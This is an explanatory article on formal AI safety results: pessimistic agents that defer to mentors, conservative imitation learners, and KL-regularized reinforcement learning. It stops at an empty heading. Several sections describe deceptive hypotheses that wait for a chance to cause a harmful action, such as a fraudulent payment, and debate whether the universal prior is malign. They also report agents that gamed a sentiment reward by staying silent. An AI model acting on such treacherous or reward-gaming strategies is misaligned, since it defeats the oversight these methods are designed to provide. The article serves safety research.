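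The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. For the robot with β = 0.98, Y is 0.6. If it samples a model in which the bridge is sound and a mentor model that would cross it, X is 0.9, and the robot defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a 15% probability. If the mentor then crosses safely, the robot can drop the model in which the bridge collapses and may cross without deferring next time.

The random number Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent has some chance of deferring even when the mentor's advantage is slight. Z is also sometimes greater than 1, so whenever Y is above zero, the agent has some chance of acting for itself and learning from the results.

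Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number. They then prove two results that, like those for Mentee, hold in the limit: the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. In the proof, all the models in the top set eventually make nearly the same predictions as the true environment about the agent's own course of action, so the worst case among them approaches the truth and pessimism no longer makes the agent undervalue what it is doing.

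### The precedent theorem

The safety result is much stronger because it covers the agent's whole life from the first step. It concerns unprecedented events. An event E is a set of histories, and it happens when the history so far, together with the action just chosen, belongs to the set. Theorem 11 of the paper gives the probability that the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time:

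$$P\left[\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}\right]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves exactly like it until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier observations don't change the ratio of the copy's weight to the true world's weight. This ratio is the constant c_E. If the copy starts with a thousandth of the true world's weight, the ratio is still a thousandth after a million steps without E.

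Now suppose the copy's weight is greater than 1 − β. The models outside the top set have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so the copy must be in the top set. Any plan that causes E at once therefore has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that plan. If none does, then Y = 0 and the agent defers to the mentor. The agent does not cause E in either case.

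It remains to show that the copy's weight stays high enough. The agent's belief in the true world can fall for a while by bad luck, and its belief in the copy falls in proportion. But the inverse of the belief in the true world behaves like the price of a share in a fair market, where the next price equals the present one on average. If the price had more than a 1 in c chance of ever growing c-fold, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it did, which is impossible in a fair market. So the probability that the belief in the true world ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Substituting the c at which the copy could drop out of the top set gives the bound.

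Suppose that w(μ) is 0.01, c_E is 0.001, and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. They need

$$1-\beta = 0.01\times 0.001\times 0.01 = 10^{-7},$$

so β must be 0.9999999. The agent may leave out only models with a combined weight of less than one in ten million.

The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. They also don't need a separate allowance for each danger. In the proof, the guarantee can fail only if the belief in the true world falls too far, and this is the same chance event for every E. The 1% in the example therefore covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.001 together.

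### What the bound demands

Designers could relax the requirement on β by letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. It would not raise c_E, though, because observing a world in which E hasn't happened can't change the weight of the copy relative to the true world.

The value of c_E may be extremely small for a complicated event. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, c_E shrinks by a factor of about a thousand for every ten extra bits needed to describe the event. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much information as 12 typed characters, β would have to be within about 10⁻³⁴ of 1.

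This is less of a problem when a complicated catastrophe requires something simple that is also unprecedented. For example, if an agent has never sent a message outside its laboratory, any disaster it causes by sending one would break that simpler precedent. A β high enough to keep the agent from breaking that precedent also protects against every disaster that depends on doing so.

The event must also be simple enough for the agent to model. Cohen and Hutter limit the time and memory that the agent's world-models may use. The test for whether E has happened must fit within a related limit, since otherwise the agent may have no model that includes the test. If the agent's world-models include every model that runs in polynomial time, for example, the theorem covers any event that a program can recognize from the history in polynomial time.

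The theorem protects harmless precedents as strictly as important ones. An agent that has only ever painted fences white may refuse to paint one green unless the mentor does so first. Reaching the thousandth time step is also an unprecedented event, and every action causes it. If the copy of the world that ends there is in the top set, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so the mentor has to take that step. With β very close to 1, the top set may at first contain so many copies of the world with imaginary disasters that the mentor chooses nearly every action. The probability of deferring still goes to 0, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

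The paper mentions a similar problem in Chris Gaskett's 2003 reinforcement learning experiments, where planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Choosing β below 1 avoids that extreme, but the precedent theorem gives designers a reason to raise β towards 1.

### When the mentor breaks the precedent

The theorem allows the mentor to cause E. After that, E is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may cause it again. This is how the agent becomes allowed to do new things, but it also means the mentor's mistakes can become precedents.

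This problem does not arise for the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation. The mentor can't cause this event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it either, provided the event is simple enough to model. However, the mentor's probability of taking the action must be exactly zero. If the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking it, this result does not rule out the agent taking it every day.

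Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, and found a counterexample in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, so the mentor averages 0.75. For every value of β, the agent's share of heads stays above one half in the long run. An observer who sees only the choices, and who compares the hypothesis of a fair coin with that of a coin slightly biased towards heads, is certain to eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. The probability of this would be small if the mentor made every choice.

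This example also shows a weakness in relying on the mentor. The observer's becoming 99% sure is itself both unprecedented and simple, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause it. Since it is certain to happen, the mentor will probably make the decisive flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. Designers therefore have to trust the mentor both when working alone and in situations that the agent has helped to create, where an ordinary action may have an unusual result.

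However, an agent that always acted like its mentor could not outperform the mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do somewhat better than a human mentor, because they think people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. This argument is informal, and it is less persuasive for the values of β that the precedent theorem may require. An agent with β = 0.9999999 could be sure to exploit a pattern only if the pattern were almost certain to be real.

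### A guarantee that counts every loss

All three agents can satisfy their performance theorems even after a disaster. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a bound on regret, which does count the losses from a disaster, for an agent that can ask an advisor to act in a world with traps. The agent samples one hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while, but acts for itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. With a discount factor of γ, its average regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of times it delegates is, with high probability, at most of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, so that the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the scale of delegation grows only tenfold. This result needs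 stronger assumptions. The agent must have a finite list of hypotheses, each with finitely many states. The advisor must never enter a trap and must always have at least some small chance of choosing the best action. The designers must also set the algorithm's parameters in advance for one particular γ. Cohen and Hutter's mentor can be any policy to which the agent gives positive prior weight, and their environments can depend on the whole history, but no regret bound is possible in a setting that general.

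## An imitation learner with a bound on unlikely events

Mentee, BoMAI and the pessimistic agent all seek reward, so each has reasons to depart from what its mentor would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that receives no reward. This imitator tries to choose each action with the same probability as a demonstrator, a person or policy that it can ask to act in its place, and it asks less often as it learns. A theorem limits how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had chosen every action.

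Earlier theory of imitation covered only environments that restart. A driving program, for example, can average its mistakes over many attempts only if it gets a new car after every crash. Mistakes also take an imitator into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it has nothing to copy, so the standard bound on an ordinary imitator's errors grows with the square of the length of an attempt.

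The new imitator needs no restarts and keeps learning for as long as it runs. The environment and the demonstrator may both be partly random and depend on the whole history. The main assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the imitator's hypotheses.

### Acting only where the models agree

The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior weight w(π) for each. It updates these weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose:

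$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\;\text{demonstrator acted at }k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

It then ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A policy belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α makes the set larger.

The imitator performs each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

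Suppose an imitator handles refund requests for a shop and has three models of the employee who normally does this:

| Model | Posterior | Refund | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.1, the top set contains only A and B because model C's weight is below 0.1. The imitator refunds with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.01, the set also includes C, so the probability of an unassisted refund falls to 0 and the probability of asking rises to 0.6.

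If A is the true policy and α is 0.1, the customer gets a refusal with probability 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, compared with 0.4 from the employee. In general, as long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator alone takes an action no more often than the demonstrator would, and asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total therefore satisfies

$$P(\text{action }a\text{ with the imitator})\;\le\;(1+\theta)\,P(\text{action }a\text{ with the demonstrator}).$$

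The results about whole sequences of events all rest on this inequality.

### How long the imitator keeps asking

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the probability that this policy never leaves the top set:

$$P[\text{the true policy is always in the top set}]\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The true policy can leave only if its posterior weight falls below α. The probability of this is at most α/w, by the fair-market argument behind the precedent theorem. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, the probability is at most 1%. Designers rarely know w, so they have to estimate it, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general advice on how to do so.

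Theorem 1 limits the asking. If the imitator can choose among |𝒜| actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\; s,\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The cube arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it asks. If a learner could see every action, the expected sum of its squared disagreements would be finite. The imitator asks with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

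A finite sum of cubes forces θ towards zero, but it does not limit the number of questions. If the imitator asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The bound grows quickly as w shrinks. α must be smaller than w, and halving both multiplies the bound by about 16. The error bound for an ordinary Bayes mixture grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this rapid growth a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible. Letting the demonstrator act alone for a while can raise w, as it can for the pessimistic agent. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model, but if each wrong model errs at a different step, the weight hardly changes.

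### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

An imitator could choose nearly the right action at every step and still cause very different events, because one unusual action can change everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of whole sequences of actions and observations with the imitator in place (Pⁱ) and with the demonstrator always acting (Pᵈ). The comparison assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and that event E holds, meaning the true policy stays in the top set.

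Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between the two distributions after t steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t\left(P^i\,\|\,P^d\right)\;\le\;\frac{s^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\;t^{2/3}-\log\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

If the imitator runs a thousand times longer, the bound grows only about a hundredfold, so the bound on average divergence per step falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. The divergence takes the imitator's distribution as its first argument, so it is large when the imitator causes events that the demonstrator would hardly ever cause. It is much less sensitive to rare things that the demonstrator does and the imitator omits. This is the right order for safety, because failing to copy a rare behavior usually matters less than causing a new kind of accident.

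Theorem 5 applies to any single event B, such as a serious accident. If B has probability p within t steps under the demonstrator, then

$$P^i(B\text{ and }E)\;\le\;\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

Cohen and colleagues bounded the probabilities of events rather than an average loss because people tend to keep the worst outcomes rare. A rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should therefore worry designers much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%.

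As p approaches zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. It shrinks polylogarithmically, roughly as one over the cube of log(1/p). To make the bound a thousand times smaller, the logarithm has to become ten times larger, which means raising p to about the tenth power. The bound also says nothing at all until it falls below 1, which happens only when p is below roughly

$$e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}.$$

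This number is tiny even for a very small problem. With two actions, a prior weight of ½ on the true policy, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, s is 1.2 × 10⁸ and the threshold is about 10⁻²¹⁴⁰⁰. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against an accident that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs.

The weakness comes from multiplying the factor 1 + θ over many steps. Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, and B might be a rare case in which the imitator keeps asking for far longer than usual. The proof has to allow for a very large product in that case.

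The guarantee is much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the imitator can't cause such an event while the true policy is in the top set. The probability that it ever does is at most α/w, however long it runs. But the demonstrator's probability of causing the event must be exactly zero, as with the pessimistic agent's mentor, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a person who might cause it by pressing the wrong key.

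### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small invented problem. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a look that suits Instagram. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The employee follows these probabilities by intuition and couldn't write them down. With twelve unknown probabilities and three possible values for each, there are 3¹² = 531,441 models of her.

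A client quits once some wrong set of probabilities fits the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits at the first recommendation of a restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

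The imitator was very cautious at first. In one run, the employee had a true probability of 0.22 of recommending to the second client a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star but neither of the other features. At step 1,000, the imitator would make this choice unaided with a probability of only 0.11, because one model in the top set gave the choice that probability, even though the true model was about four million times more probable than that one.

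A rough calculation explains the number of questions. To exclude a model that assigns probability 2/3 where the true probability is 1/3, the evidence must favour the truth by a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 46.5 doublings. Each answer from the employee doubles or halves the odds, with an average gain of a third of a doubling, so excluding the model takes about 140 answers per client. For three clients that makes 420, which is not far from 487. The number of questions in this problem therefore depends on the logarithm of 1/α.

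The theorem's bound depends on the cube of 1/α instead. The published posterior odds fit a uniform prior, so w is 1/531,441. There are 17 actions, 16 combinations of features and one for doing nothing. The bound is then

$$17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx2.2\times10^{50}.$$

The sum that the bound limits cannot exceed 32,768 in these runs, because no θ is above 1. A less cautious choice of α, 10⁻⁸, would still give a bound of about 2 × 10³².

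Such a bound is useless for predicting how much time the employee must spend. It does show that the sum is finite, and therefore that the imitator asks less and less often, whenever the list of models contains the true model. The proof has to cover lists on which each answer rules out only one wrong model. In the restaurant problem, almost every answer is evidence for or against a large share of the models at once, so the imitator learns much faster than the bound guarantees.

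The other theorems also differ in how much they explain. The chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or about five in a billion. This is a real guarantee for the client who always wants a Michelin star, because the employee would never recommend a restaurant without one. For the clients who judge by long-run frequencies, Theorem 5 applies only to events with probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). A cruder argument gives a better bound. Since 1 + θ is at most 2, the imitator can multiply an event's probability by at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. This bound is still too weak to be useful, so the simulation is the only evidence that these clients will stay.

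### Hypotheses that wait for their moment

Each model of the employee is a fixed set of probabilities, but a list of all computable policies would also include programs that pursue their own goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making that model's objective match the one its designers trained it for.

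The danger in a Bayes mixture is a deceptive hypothesis, a program that predicts the demonstrator accurately, which keeps its posterior weight high, until a false prediction would serve its own goal. Suppose an imitator runs a company's payments desk by imitating a clerk. A deceptive hypothesis with a posterior of 0.6 has predicted the clerk perfectly for a year, and now predicts that the clerk will send all the company's money to an unfamiliar account. The true model has a posterior of 0.4 and gives this transfer a probability of zero. An imitator that follows its most probable model makes the transfer, and one that samples from the whole mixture makes it with probability 0.6.

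The conservative imitator takes the minimum, which is zero, so it asks the clerk. The deceptive hypothesis had ruled out a refusal, so its posterior drops to zero when the clerk declines to send the money. A million such hypotheses together would do no better, since adding models to the top set can lower the minimum but never raise it. The most any of them can do is make the imitator ask the clerk instead of acting on its own.

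This protection lasts only while the true policy is in the top set. If deceptive hypotheses hold so much weight that the true policy falls below the share α, the imitator will take any action they agree on. Even when the true policy is in the set, deceptive hypotheses can influence when the imitator asks, which could make an action the clerk rarely takes up to twice as likely at a given step.

### How many questions deception can force

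In the AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) announced the result as a bound on what mesa-optimizers could accomplish, but did not claim that eliminating them in practice would be easy. Proofs on this subject were rare. Three months later, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) described most work on inner alignment as informal or semi-formal.

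In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which the imitator has to ask for help at every decision. There are N hypotheses about a person, one of them correct, and N decisions that could be catastrophic. At one of these decisions, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis differs from the correct one. The imitator has to ask every time because it cannot tell which decision is dangerous. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a detailed model of a person.

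Cohen agreed, and added that his own bound was worse than 1/w. But he thought the case was unrealistic at the start of learning, when most wrong hypotheses are just bad predictors. If each answer halves the weight of the wrong models, 20 answers reduce it by a factor of about a million. After that, the remaining models might be competent ones that deliberately err at different times. The number of questions should then depend on how much weight these treacherous models have relative to the true model.

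Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the malign ones together have at most ε. The algorithm acts when the hypotheses for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, because the malign ones cannot then have changed the result. It also acts when all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks. While much more weight than ε survives, a question arises only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. Later answers each remove at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The number of questions is therefore of the order of

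$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, this gives about 17 questions, ignoring constant factors, whereas 1/δ is 1,000.

Christiano accepted this for people who act deterministically. For people who act partly at random, he expected a number on the order of (ε/δ)², since a deceptive model could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. Cohen warned that the extension might not be easy, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

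Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when deceptive models would err. The demonstrator would have to answer the most questions if the models erred at different moments. Cohen argued that each model would err at the most valuable moments, so many would err together and a single answer would expose them all. He compared them to firms that compete until none makes a profit. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid moments when it predicted that others would trigger a question, just as a firm with many possible markets would leave the crowded ones. Christiano's argument seems stronger for models that can predict one another, although neither offered a proof.

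### Is the universal prior malign?

The main disagreement is over the ratio ε/δ, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He based this on an argument that Solomonoff's universal prior is malign, meaning that it gives deceptive programs more weight than honest ones.

A program that predicts a stream of data from the laws of physics also needs a "bridge rule", which picks out that stream from everything else in the universe and may take many bits to write down. A short program can also describe a different universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior for important decisions, and try to influence those decisions. They would simulate the situations most worth influencing, predict accurately to gain credibility, and then make a false prediction when it benefited them. Since they consider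 only important situations, their program may need fewer bits to specify the right one. If it is 100 bits shorter overall than the first program, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

Cohen's best guess was that a treacherous model needs more bits than an honest one. It has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the demonstrator's behavior should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a longer one, and the longer one might be the honest model. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 more bits than an effective treacherous one.

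Cohen also pointed out that a high ratio need not mean many questions. If a single treacherous model has n times the weight of the truth, one answer is enough to stop it. Many questions are necessary only if many separate treacherous models outweigh the truth. This is a good reply about the demonstrator's time, but α is still hard to choose. If even one treacherous model has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the truth, the truth is in the top set only when α is below about 10⁻³⁰, and the bound on asking then contains a factor of at least 10⁹⁰.

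Kosoy at first doubted that the ratio could be large unless people were already living in such a simulation, but later withdrew the argument. She then proposed changing the prior to penalize long descriptions of physics but allow long bridge rules if they are easy to compute. The deceptive program would lose its advantage, because the prior would no longer penalize an honest bridge rule much. Christiano thought a prior could be bad in many other ways and that an attacker might exploit any error its designers left. Kosoy was more optimistic, since many such errors would affect honest and deceptive hypotheses similarly. Nobody in the discussion could calculate the ratio for any realistic class of models.

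### The cost of running many models

The minimum rule requires the imitator to evaluate every model in its top set, which can contain up to 1/α models. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run only one hypothesis most of the time, much as training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable model. Comparing enough hypotheses to include the true one would multiply the computation for each decision by about ε/δ, which might be practical if that factor were ten but not if it were 2¹⁰⁰.

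Kosoy hoped that an efficient program could track several plausible hypotheses without running them all. She noted that a deceptive program does something similar, because it reasons about both itself and the world it is trying to influence. Christiano answered that nobody knew how to write the program she hoped for, and that the deceptive program has an easier task because it considers only a short list of possibilities.

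He also asked whether it is always safe for an imitator to stop and ask for help. If thousands of imitators controlled parts of a power grid, deceptive models might make them all ask in the same minute, and the operators could not answer them all. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the demonstrator acts immediately whenever the imitator asks.

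## Reinforcement learning constrained by an imitator

Even a perfect imitator would do no better than its demonstrator, so developers who want better performance add reinforcement learning. With language models, they usually train a base policy to predict text that people wrote, then train the model further to get reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the base policy. This method is called KL regularization. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes all the leading language models of the time as agents of this kind. It proves that the penalty can give little protection when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, and reports an experiment in which part of the same failure appeared in a real language model.

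### Why the order of the divergence matters

Let π be the agent's policy and β the base policy. The penalty depends on the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where a is a whole sequence of actions. This is the average evidence that someone watching the agent would get that its actions came from π and not from β. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

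Suppose the base policy would delete a company's records one time in a million, and the agent deletes them half the time. The divergence is then 6.2 nats. With the base policy first, it would be only 0.7 nats, because the average would be over the actions of the base policy, which almost never deletes anything. Developers therefore put the agent's policy first, just as the bound for the imitation learner put the imitator's distribution first. The divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

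Total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property. It measures how much probability moves but not which actions receive it, so a limit of 0.01 would let the agent move 1% of its probability to an action that the base policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the agent's expected utility become more likely, which is the worst way to deviate from the base policy when maximizing that utility is dangerous.

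KL regularization becomes unreliable when the base policy only approximates the people whom the designers trust. Suppose the trusted policy τ never presses a certain button, while the base policy and the agent both press it with probability 0.01. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)=-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\infty .$$

Training the base policy β to imitate the trusted policy τ makes KL(τ‖β) small. But even if the agent π is also close to β, KL(π‖τ) can be infinite.

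The agent in this example is no more dangerous than the imitator. An agent that maximizes reward can do much more harm, because it can look for actions that the imitator has not ruled out and take them every time.

### The price of switching to a new behaviour

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a base policy ξ, a Bayes mixture with Solomonoff's prior that has been updated on the actions of trusted people over some period. The agent maximizes a utility function U, such as its total reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind cases where near-maximal reward is dangerous because the agent can get it only by taking control of its reward.

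Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For every program in the mixture there is a modified program that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a near-optimal policy π*. The modified program needs extra code to recognize E, compute U and search for the policy. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2 to the power of minus Δ times the original's prior weight. The two programs predicted everything before E equally well, so the ratio of their weights has not changed by the time E happens. Across the whole mixture, the modified programs together hold at least 2 to the minus Δ of the belief, and they all now predict π*. For every later sequence of actions a, therefore,

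$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2 .$$

The price of switching to the near-optimal policy is thus at most the length of the extra code, converted from bits to nats. (The theorem as printed in 2024 divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms this makes the bound about twice as large as it needs to be, so the printed theorem is still true.)

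The search also needs a threshold for deciding when a policy is good enough, which is the target utility multiplied by the mixture's probability of the history so far. This threshold may be extremely small, but it can still have a short description. Ten significant binary digits specify the target to well within 1%, and an exponent of a billion takes about 30 more bits.

If Δ is 100 bits, switching policies adds at most 69 nats of divergence from the base policy, however long the agent lives. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action. The agent also doesn't have to cause E. Unless its goal is urgent, it can follow the base policy, which adds no divergence, until something simple and new happens, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

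The modified programs resemble the copy of the world in the precedent theorem for the pessimistic agent. But that copy gives the agent a reason to avoid E, while the modified programs make it easier for the agent to depart from the trusted policy after E.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the required divergence, so it does not show which budgets are safe or that a very tight one fails. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the extra code small, but even a 200-character program is 1,600 bits long, or about 1,100 nats.

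### Why more training data hardly helps

The bound does not depend directly on how long the imitator has watched the trusted people. More data can raise it only if simple events occur in the meantime, so that the simplest event yet to occur takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

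The proof relies on the fact that reaching any new time step is unprecedented, and some later step always has a short description. For example, step 2⁴⁰ comes just after step 10¹², and step 2⁸⁰ comes just after step 10²⁴. The exponent 40 has six binary digits and 80 has seven, so squaring the length of the history adds roughly one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the bound.

A neural network may have no tendency to expect new behaviour at step 2⁴⁰. The practical concern is ordinary surprises. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

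### A teacher who stops talking

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art at the time, as the base policy. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model rated from 0 to 1 how positive it sounded, and the agent received this rating as its reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

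Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues could not get this to work, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or, with a larger penalty, never learned one. They instead designed a network that kept the agent's total divergence over a conversation within a fixed budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

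A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in one conversation in 22,000. With 20 nats, the figure is one in 485 million.

The agents learned to say nothing. The sentiment model scored an empty student reply at a neutral 0.5, and when the teacher was silent, the student tended to fall silent too. The agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the remaining budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the agents with that budget used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

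Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won.

| Question | Budget 20 against base | Budget 10 against base | Budget 20 against budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3 to 88.7 | 15.3 to 84.7 | 17.7 to 82.3 |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0 to 96.0 | 29.0 to 71.0 | 14.3 to 85.7 |

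They also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. This halved the allowance per token, yet empty lines stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

Their argument has four steps: an imitator can't rule out some things its demonstrator would never do; an agent can exploit this; near-optimal policies are simple; and imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. They say the experiment doesn't test the third step, because silence, though probably the best policy for this reward, is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

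The experiment also lacks a direct comparison with people. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 in the training data would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents with 10 nats were further from real people than from Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted how many teachers do this. The agents also did not wait for an unprecedented event, so the result supports the idea that continuing a simple pattern adds little KL divergence more than it supports the theorem.

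### A more cautious base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator, ν, as the base policy instead. Because ν gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set assigns, ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action as long as the demonstrator's true policy, μ, is in the set. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu).$$

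So any agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. In the refund example, model A is the employee's true policy and refunds with probability 0.6, while the imitator refunds unaided with probability 0.5. An agent that always refunds has a divergence of 0.69 nats per request from the imitator and 0.51 from the employee.

The agent must also be free to ask for help. The imitator's probabilities for refunding and refusing add up to 0.9, so an agent that always decided for itself would use at least 0.105 nats per request and exhaust a budget of 10 nats within about 95 requests. If the models in the top set disagreed completely, every action would have probability zero and the agent could only ask for help.

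This repair works best against things the demonstrator would never do. An agent with a budget of 10 nats could still do with certainty something that the demonstrator would do in only one of 22,000 lifetimes.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another gave the example of rewarding an AI for curing malaria, even if some of the steps would make no sense as human actions. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

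Cohen and colleagues could not test the conservative imitator because nobody knows how to compute it for a large model. One might start by training several networks and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important hypotheses.

### From imitation to bounds on harm

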